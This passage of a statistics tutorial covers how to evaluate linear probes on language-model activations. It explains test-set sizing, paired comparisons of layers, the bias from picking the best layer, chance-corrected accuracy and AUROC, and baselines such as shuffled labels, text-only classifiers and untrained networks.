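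With 600 statements, nested five-fold cross-validation is usually worth the extra computation, with grouped folds if the statements are related. The researcher can pool the 600 test results and report a Wilson interval, noting that the interval leaves out variation from the choice of training set. If one fixed test set is more practical, for instance because several teams will use it, 200 statements is a better size than 120.

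With 5,000 statements, a single split is enough for most purposes. Setting aside 1,540 for testing gives an interval of ±2 points at 80% accuracy and leaves 3,460 for training and validation. The ratio Zhu and colleagues used would give a test set of 833 and an interval of ±2.7 points. At this size, the choice of training items may change accuracy as much as the choice of test items, so it is worth training on a few different subsets to measure the variation. If the 5,000 statements cover only 50 subjects, though, adding new subjects will improve precision more than adding statements about the existing ones.

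## Comparing layers and datasets, and what to report

The intervals in the previous section describe a single accuracy, but most probing studies compare accuracies, either across layers to find which one encodes a property most clearly, or across datasets to find, for example, whether a model represents truth better than sentiment. Comparing layers is easier because researchers can test every layer on the same statements. Datasets differ in their statements, labels and often size, so their accuracies need more adjustment.

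### One split and one tuning rule for all layers

The researcher should split the statements once, before looping over the layers. If each layer had its own random split, two layers with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score about 5 points apart on 120 test statements, just because their test sets differed. Rahul and colleagues drew their sample of tokens and their folds once, then reused them for all 49 sets of activations. Within a fold, the probes for all the layers started from the same random weights.

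The researcher needs to choose the L2 penalty by the same rule at every layer, but the chosen value can differ between layers. Using one value for all layers makes those that need a stronger penalty look worse than they are. Choosing the value separately for each layer avoids this, as long as the grid of candidate values, validation statements, selection criterion and tie-breaking rule stay the same.

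Changing how tightly a probe is restricted can even reverse the ranking of two layers. Results in *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) show this, though the paper does not remark on it. The probes were trained to detect whether a short text involves ambition. Some used all 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B's activations, while others used only the 20, 40 or 80 directions in which a set of reference activations varied most.

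| Layer of Llama-3-8B | 80 directions | All 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 88% | 92% |

Layer 1 scored slightly higher than layer 15 when the probe used 80 directions, but ten points lower when it used all the coordinates. Dropping directions is a cruder restriction than an L2 penalty, so tuning λ would probably change the ranking less. But anyone who compares layers should report how they restricted the probe and check that the ranking holds under a reasonable change to that restriction.

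Researchers also have to check convergence at each layer. Gao and colleagues measured the stability of probe directions and reported the highest value across layers for each model and dataset. For the untuned probe on Gemma-7B and film-review sentiment, that value came from the first layer, where 16 of the 20 fits had reached the iteration limit, as they disclose. Fits that start from the same point and stop before converging may resemble one another for that reason alone.

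### A paired test for two layers

Suppose the probe at layer 14 classifies 99 of the 120 test statements correctly and the probe at layer 20 classifies 93 correctly, a difference of 5 points. Comparing their separate intervals would waste information, because both probes saw the same statements. The useful information is in how often they disagree:

| | Layer 20 right | Layer 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
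| **Layer 14 right** | 90 | 9 |
| **Layer 14 wrong** | 3 | 18 |

The 108 statements on which both probes are right or both are wrong say nothing about which layer is better. If the layers were equally good, each of the other 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often 12 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3. The answer is 2 × 299/4,096, or about 0.15, so a 5-point gap on 120 statements is weak evidence that layer 14 is better. SciPy computes the p-value from the two counts:

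```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
only_14 = ((pred_14 == y) & (pred_20 != y)).sum()   # 9
only_20 = ((pred_20 == y) & (pred_14 != y)).sum()   # 3
binomtest(only_14, only_14 + only_20).pvalue        # 0.146
```

If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of test statements, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from −0.6 to 10.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 5.2 points, so pairing nearly halves it. If the true rates of disagreement matched the 7.5% and 2.5% observed here, the researcher would need about 310 test statements to detect the difference 80% of the time.

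The test assumes independent statements. If several concern the same subject, the researcher can use a permutation test that swaps the two layers' results for whole subjects at random. Comparing every pair among 32 layers takes 496 tests, and up to 25 of them could have p-values below 0.05 even if all the layers were equally good. It is best to decide in advance which layers to compare, or to correct for the number of tests.

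Pairing also works across repeated splits. Gao and colleagues tested their tuned probe and xRFM, the non-linear method, on five grouped splits of CounterFact. The standard deviation of accuracy across splits was 0.75 points for the probe and 0.84 for xRFM. If the two accuracies had varied independently, their difference would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The published interval implies only 0.5, because a split that was hard for one method was usually hard for the other. Gao and colleagues computed that interval from the five differences as if the splits were independent. The Nadeau-Bengio correction would widen it from about ±0.6 to ±0.9 points, which doesn't change the conclusion that the two methods tied.

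### The bias from reporting the best layer

Many papers report the highest test accuracy over all layers. That figure is too high on average, because the best-scoring layer's accuracy is usually due partly to chance.

Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of p. Write the measured accuracy of layer l as

p + SE × (√ρ g + √(1−ρ) eₗ)

where SE is the standard error of one accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two layers. The variable g is luck that all layers share, for example from an easy test set, and eₗ is luck specific to layer l. All of these variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared luck raises or lowers every layer equally, so it does not affect which layer wins. The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed eₗ averages 2.07. The expected bias is therefore

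2.07 × SE × √(1−ρ)

| Test statements | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 600 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,540 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

These figures assume a true accuracy of 80%. Correlations between layers are usually well above zero, because probes on most layers tend to misclassify the same statements. In the example above, the correlation between layers 14 and 20 is 0.70. Neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of their residual stream, so their correlation is probably higher.

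The bias is smaller if only a few layers have accuracy close to the best. With five equally good layers and the rest much less accurate, the factor falls from 2.07 to 1.16. The bias is larger if the researcher also chooses among token positions. Three positions at each of 32 layers give 96 candidates and a factor of about 2.5. When no layer contains any signal, the best of 32 independent results on 120 statements averages 59%, which could easily be mistaken for a weak but real effect.

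The remedy is to choose the layer on the validation set and report that layer's test accuracy. Gao and colleagues do this separately for each method and each split, and break exact ties by taking the lowest layer. In nested cross-validation, the layer should be chosen in the inner loop.

Choosing a layer on validation data sometimes picks a worse one. If layer 14 is truly 5 points better than layer 20 and the two disagree as often as in the example, layer 20 would score higher on 96 validation statements about 6% of the time. The average loss is then 0.3 points, far less than the bias that choosing on validation data prevents.

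### Alternatives to a single best layer

Gao and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over all layers, which avoids having to choose a layer. This average varied less between splits, with an average standard deviation of 0.44 points for the tuned probe, compared with 0.66 at the chosen layer. But the average and the accuracy at the chosen layer measure different things. On the Cities dataset, xRFM and the tuned probe both reached 99.3% at the chosen layer, while xRFM was 2.4 points ahead on the average over layers. The two methods would therefore serve equally well for someone who needs one good probe, but xRFM would be preferable for extracting the property from layers where it is hard to read.

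A researcher who wants to build a detector can combine the layers instead of choosing one. Guo and colleagues averaged the scores of their truthfulness probes over all layers, and the average outperformed a single layer chosen on training data. Averaging helps because the layers share only some of their noise. For example, if the probes on 32 layers are each 80% accurate, and their normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the averaged score would be about 82.6% accurate.

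Guo and colleagues also tried learning a weight for each layer. This improved AUROC by at most 0.72 points over a plain average, and could do worse when there was little training data. They then stabilised the learned weights by shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards simpler values, and reported results for the shrinkage strength that did best on the test set. They describe this as a best-case comparison. Because choosing the strength this way favours the learned weights, the comparison strengthens the case for the plain average.

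A range of layers is more informative than a single peak for showing where in a network a property is easiest to extract. Rahul and colleagues report the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, and the unbroken range of layers that score at least 95% of the peak. They present both as descriptive summaries rather than confidence intervals.

The 95% rule works for a score with a baseline close to zero, such as the macro-F1 for 57 speech sounds, but it can mislead for two-class accuracy. If the peak is 52%, 95% of it is 49.4%, so a layer at chance (50%) would qualify. Applying the rule only to the part of the accuracy above chance avoids this problem. With a peak of 80% and a chance level of 50%, the cut-off is then 78.5% instead of 76%.

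### "First layer above 60%"

Some studies summarise an accuracy curve by where it first crosses a threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports the first layer to reach 60% accuracy and the first training checkpoint at which accuracy averaged over layers reaches 70%. The study followed a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, through 37 early checkpoints, using sentence pairs that differ in moral content, sentiment or grammar.

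Reporting the first layer whose accuracy reaches a threshold has a similar bias to reporting the best layer, because noise at any one of many layers can push accuracy over the threshold. With 120 balanced test statements and no signal, a single layer reaches 60% about 1.8% of the time. If the errors of 32 layers were independent, at least one layer would reach 60% about 44% of the time. Correlated errors make this less likely, but the first crossing still tends to come too early.

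The threshold may also be low enough for an untrained network to cross it. In the same study, probes for morally loaded words averaged 58.6% accuracy before the network had any training. The study also measured how much random noise in a layer's activations was needed to bring probe accuracy below 60%, and recorded the smallest level tried, 0.1, for any layer that was already below. The noise level for the untrained network's early layers averaged 1.4, so at least one of them must have been above 60% before noise was added.

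When accuracy rises slowly, a small error in accuracy causes a large error in the step at which it crosses a threshold. If accuracy rises by 2 points per 1,000 steps, an error of 5 points shifts the crossing by 2,500 steps. The study used four different splits to train one type of probe, which had to judge the morality of an action from its context, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Accuracy crossed 70% at step 4,000 on two splits and at step 7,000 on the other two. The study places this ability before grammar, which crossed 70% at step 6,000 on its only split. Two of the four splits would reverse that order, so the data are not enough to establish which ability came first.

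Publishing the whole accuracy curve is better than reporting only the layer where it crosses a threshold. Researchers who report a crossing can make it more reliable by requiring the curve to stay above the threshold for several layers, and by resampling the test statements to see how much the crossing moves. Setting the threshold halfway between the baseline and the peak avoids an arbitrary number.

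### Why raw accuracies from different datasets do not compare

An accuracy of 60% is a weak result with two balanced classes and a fairly good one with five. Theodoridis and colleagues faced this problem because some of their probes counted objects from zero to four while others chose between two answers. They used chance-corrected accuracy:

(accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

The rescaled accuracy, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect probe. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 when chance is 20%, and 0.2 when chance is 50%.

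The correction also multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − chance). The two-class test sets had 100 images and the five-class ones had 250. If the images were independent, a corrected accuracy of 0.6 would have a standard error of 0.08 with two classes and 0.04 with five.

Theodoridis and colleagues set negative values to zero. This makes a heat map easier to read, but it raises the average above zero for layers with no signal. It also hides accuracy well below chance, which can be a sign that related statements have opposite labels in the training and test sets. Rahul and colleagues kept the negative scores of their regression probes, which is better in a table.

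Chance correction does not make two tasks equally hard. Suppose a layer shows perfectly whether any pedestrians are present but nothing about how many. A probe for presence would have a corrected accuracy of 1. A probe for the number of pedestrians, from zero to four, would get every "zero" right and a quarter of the rest, for an accuracy of 40% and a corrected accuracy of 0.25.

With unbalanced classes, the researcher has to define "chance". Suppose 90% of the examples are negative, and a probe with 92% accuracy labels 10% of all examples positive. Always predicting "negative" would be 90% accurate, and using that as chance gives the probe a corrected accuracy of 0.2. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, uses the same formula but defines chance as the agreement expected if the predictions and labels were unrelated. Here that agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.56. The two definitions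 give the same value when the test classes are balanced, as they were for Theodoridis and colleagues.

### When balanced accuracy or AUROC is better

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so its chance level for two classes is 50% whatever their proportions. It is a good choice when those proportions are an accident of data collection. But it still depends on the probe's threshold, which depends on the class proportions in the training data.

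Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, with means two standard deviations apart. The table compares a balanced dataset with one in which 10% of the examples are positive, with the threshold chosen to maximise accuracy on each.

| Measure | 50% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |
| Corrected accuracy (majority baseline) | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 72% |
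| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The classes are equally well separated in both datasets, and only AUROC shows this. Raw accuracy is higher on the unbalanced dataset, while corrected and balanced accuracy are higher on the balanced one. AUROC is therefore usually the best of these measures for comparing how clearly a layer encodes two properties. Accuracy is better when someone will use the probe with a fixed threshold.

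None of these measures corrects for wrong labels. If a random fraction ε of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong, a probe with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, a perfect probe scores 1 − ε. With 10% wrong labels, a probe that is really 90% accurate scores 82%. Label errors multiply corrected accuracy by 1 − 2ε, which in this example lowers it from 0.8 to 0.64. A researcher can estimate ε by checking a sample of the labels by hand, then divide the measured corrected accuracy by 1 − 2ε.

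The formula fails when the label errors follow a pattern that the probe can learn. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o label their texts, after refining its instructions until it matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels. A probe could learn some of GPT-4o's systematic mistakes from the training set and be marked correct for repeating them on the test set. The probe's accuracy then measures agreement with GPT-4o, which may be higher or lower than agreement with people.

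### Matching the number of training examples

A probe trained on more examples is usually more accurate, so part of the difference in accuracy between two datasets may come from their size. On the learning curve assumed in the previous section, 384 training statements give an accuracy of 79.9%, while ten times as many give 84.1%. A researcher could mistake that gap for a difference in how clearly the model represents the properties the two datasets test.

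Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples, n, in 12 settings with a fixed number of coordinates, p (see the section on the L2 penalty). Measured accuracy followed the trend their theory predicts, with rank correlations from 0.60 to 1.00 and a median of 0.86.

However, each rank correlation is computed from only six training sizes. With six points, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and only half the settings reach that. The prediction also used more than n/p. Gao and colleagues estimated the signal and noise in the probe by comparing its scores with those of an auxiliary classifier, which they used in place of the true direction, and then put the signal-to-noise ratio into the accuracy formula.

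The test could not show whether n/p or n itself matters, but this makes no difference when comparing datasets on one layer, because p is the same. The researcher should cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller one, tune C again, and average over several random subsets. The test sets can stay at full size, since a larger test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise without raising it.

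When comparing models of different widths, the researcher has to choose between matching n and matching n/p. With the same n, the wider model has a lower n/p and may be at a disadvantage. However, activation coordinates are highly correlated, so their number overstates how many directions the probe has to learn. Matching n is useful in practice because it shows how well each model's activations work for someone with 384 labelled statements.

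A learning curve is more informative than a comparison at any single matched training size. In the running example, the researcher could train on 48, 96, 192 and 384 statements from each dataset and plot the accuracies. If one dataset's curve is higher throughout, the ranking does not depend on training size within that range. If the curves cross, one property may take fewer statements to learn but have a lower maximum accuracy, and a single ranking would be misleading.

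### Shuffled labels

A baseline repeats the analysis after removing something that should matter. In a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels across examples, trains the probe as before and measures its accuracy. Accuracy clearly above chance means that information has leaked from the test set or the code has a bug.

Rahul and colleagues ran this baseline at every layer. It scored a macro-F1 of about 0.015 on speech sounds, compared with 0.65 for the real probe at its peak. At the last layer the real probe scored only 0.08, a low score but still about five times the baseline. The baseline also revealed a weakness in their regression probes. At some deep layers its scores were strongly negative and varied widely between folds, so the researchers avoided drawing conclusions from single points there.

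Shuffling the labels has to come before every step that uses them. In the earlier example of choosing 25 coordinates using all 600 statements, coin-toss labels gave 73% accuracy on the test set. A researcher who chose the coordinates with the real labels and only then shuffled the labels would get about 50% and miss the mistake.

The method of shuffling matters just as much. With the 300 pairs of paraphrases from the section on splitting, a row-wise split gave 82% accuracy at a layer that held no information about truth. If the researcher shuffles individual labels, paraphrases no longer share a label, so baseline accuracy is 50% and the leak goes unnoticed. Giving each pair one random label instead preserves the leak and exposes it, because baseline accuracy is then also about 82%. Labels that belong to whole groups should therefore be shuffled between groups. In true-and-false contrast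 pairs, the researcher should decide at random for each pair whether to swap its two labels.

Random labels on one set of texts can teach a probe nothing about new texts, however flexible the probe is, so a low test score after such training does not show that the probe is unable to learn the concepts by itself. Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised the labels of their training and validation sets and tested on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50%, and they concluded that their probes were not learning the concepts by themselves. The result shows that the procedure works properly, but measuring a probe's capacity to memorise requires control tasks of the kind described earlier.

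Shuffling the labels also gives a fair comparison for results that involve selection. The researcher repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, on 100 shuffled versions of the labels and counts how many score at least as high as the real result. This also works for the best test accuracy over layers, because each shuffled run takes its highest score over the same layers and can gain from chance in the same way.

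### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the words of each statement instead of the network's activations. It is usually a logistic regression on word counts, with the same data split as the probe. If it is as accurate as the probe, the labels may be predictable from vocabulary alone, and the probe gives no evidence that the network has computed anything further.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates* includes such a baseline for each of its datasets. The next table compares these baselines with the probes' accuracy at the last checkpoint studied, averaged over layers. The final column shows the result of the formula for chance-corrected accuracy, with the text-only score in place of chance.

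| Dataset | Text only | Probe | Share of the gap closed | First step above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 96% | 0.71 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 80% | 98% | 0.88 | 2,000 |
| Morality from context | 63% | 77% | 0.38 | 5,000 |
| Grammar | 59% | 77% | 0.45 | 6,000 |

The easier a dataset was for the text-only classifier, the earlier its probe crossed 70%. By the study's own account, the order of the crossings therefore cannot separate what the model learned from how easy the words made each task.

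Testing on new vocabulary gives stronger evidence. The study built its context-dependent pairs in four ways, trained probes on three kinds of pair and tested them on the fourth. On the fully trained model, the probes averaged 84.8% accuracy and the word-count classifier 59.8%. The four kinds shared almost no distinguishing words, so the probes could not have reached this accuracy by recognising particular words.

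Averaged activations from layer 0, taken before any transformer layer, are a convenient substitute for word counts. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a probe on these reached 87% accuracy for ambition. Probes on the last token reached 91% to 92% at the middle and final layers, so most of that accuracy is available without any processing of context. The probe can still be useful, because texts about ambition do use different words and a monitor may legitimately rely on them, but the layer 0 result limits what can be concluded about the model from the 92%.

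Layer 0 is a poor baseline when the probe reads only the last token. In the same study, layer 0 accuracy was close to 50%, because the vector at that layer depends only on one word or punctuation mark. Comparing later layers with that figure would make the network's contribution look much larger than it is.

### Random embeddings and untrained networks

"Random embeddings" can mean two things. Abdelwahab and colleagues replaced the input tokens with random ones when they computed the training activations, then tested on real texts. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. Random tokens break the link between text and label, so this control tests much the same thing as shuffling the labels.

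The stricter baseline from the first section, an untrained network with random weights, still receives the real text, so its activations depend on the words and their order. If the probe does nearly as well on this network as on the trained one, the network's training has contributed little to the result. This is most likely for properties with strong surface cues, such as dialect and sentiment.

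A low score on the untrained network can also come from the probe. Probes on the untrained OLMo model averaged 58.6% on morally loaded words, although word counts alone gave 86%. The model's averaged activations should preserve much of the information about which words occurred. The probes may have failed to extract it because of their fixed training recipe (see the section on standardising).

| Baseline | What a high score would mean |
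|---|---|
| Most common class | The classes are unbalanced |
| Shuffled labels | Leakage or a bug |
| Labels shuffled by group | The probe recognises related examples |
| Text only | The words give away the label |
| Untrained network | The architecture preserves enough information without training |

### A reporting table

The table below is filled in for the running example, assuming the 600 statements form 300 contrast pairs. Its results are invented, like the rest of the example.

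| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Activations | Exact model revision, last token, 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates, float32 |
| Counts (true/false) | Training 192/192, validation 48/48, test 60/60 |
| Grouping rule | Both statements about a subject stay in the same part |
| Scaler | Separate for each layer, fitted on the 384 training statements, refitted on 480 for the final probe |
| Penalty grid | L2, 22 values of C from 0.00001 to 100, chosen by validation accuracy, ties to the smallest C |
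| Chosen values | C = 0.001 at layer 14 (λ = 2.6 in tuning, 2.1 after refitting), 0.0002 to 0.02 across layers |
| Solver and convergence | L-BFGS, tolerance 0.00001, at most 5,000 iterations, all 736 fits converged |
| Layer selection | Highest validation accuracy (82 of 96), ties to the lowest layer |
| Test result | Layer 14: 99 of 120 correct (82.5%), chance-corrected 0.65, AUROC 0.91 |
| Interval and method | 74.7% to 88.3%, 95% Wilson, for this probe, with statements treated as independent |
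| Comparison of layers | Layer 20: 93 of 120 correct, disagreements 9 to 3, exact McNemar p = 0.15 |
| Seeds | One split, seed 42; the fit itself involves no randomness |
| Baselines | Most common class 50.0%, labels swapped within pairs 50.2% (95% of 100 runs below 57.5%), word counts 55.0%, untrained network 56.7% |
| Released files | Code, library versions, and the label, subject, part and 32 scores of every statement |

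Most of these entries take one line each in an appendix. Rahul and colleagues come close to this standard in a short paper. They give the exact model revision, the versions of their main software libraries, the seed, the penalty, the number of training steps and how they formed the folds.

Releasing the predictions for each statement is especially useful, because readers cannot reconstruct a paired test from two accuracies. If one layer gets 99 of 120 statements right and another gets 93, they could disagree on as few as 6 statements, with the first layer right on all of them (p = 0.03), or as many as 48, with the first right on 27 and the second on 21 (p = 0.47). The scores for all 600 statements at 32 layers are only 19,200 numbers, and with them anyone can compute AUROC, group the statements differently or check which ones the probe gets wrong.

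### Checking a published figure

Few papers report everything in the table, but a reader can still judge an accuracy figure by going through these checks, starting with the ones that need the least information.

1. **Find the chance level.** Work out the accuracy of always naming the most common class. If the paper doesn't give the class proportions, the accuracy alone says very little.
2. **Find the number of test examples.** Compute the standard error, and be sceptical of differences smaller than about two standard errors unless the paper reports a paired test. Many rows from a few speakers, passages or subjects count for less than their number suggests.
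3. **Look for related examples.** If the data contain pairs, templates or repeated subjects and the paper doesn't mention grouping, assume a row-wise split. Relatives that share a label make the accuracy too high, and relatives with opposite labels make it too low.
4. **See how the researchers chose the layer.** If they seem to have picked the best test result, use the formula for the bias. With 32 layers, 1,000 independent test examples and an accuracy near 80%, it is at most about 2.6 points, and about 1.2 if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8.
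5. **Look for a text-only or untrained baseline.** Without one, a high accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract the property, but not that the network's training had anything to do with it.
6. **Check the scaling and the penalty.** Raw activations, a default C or a fixed number of training steps usually make accuracy too low. They matter most when the paper concludes that a layer lacks a property, or that a new method beats a linear probe by a few points.
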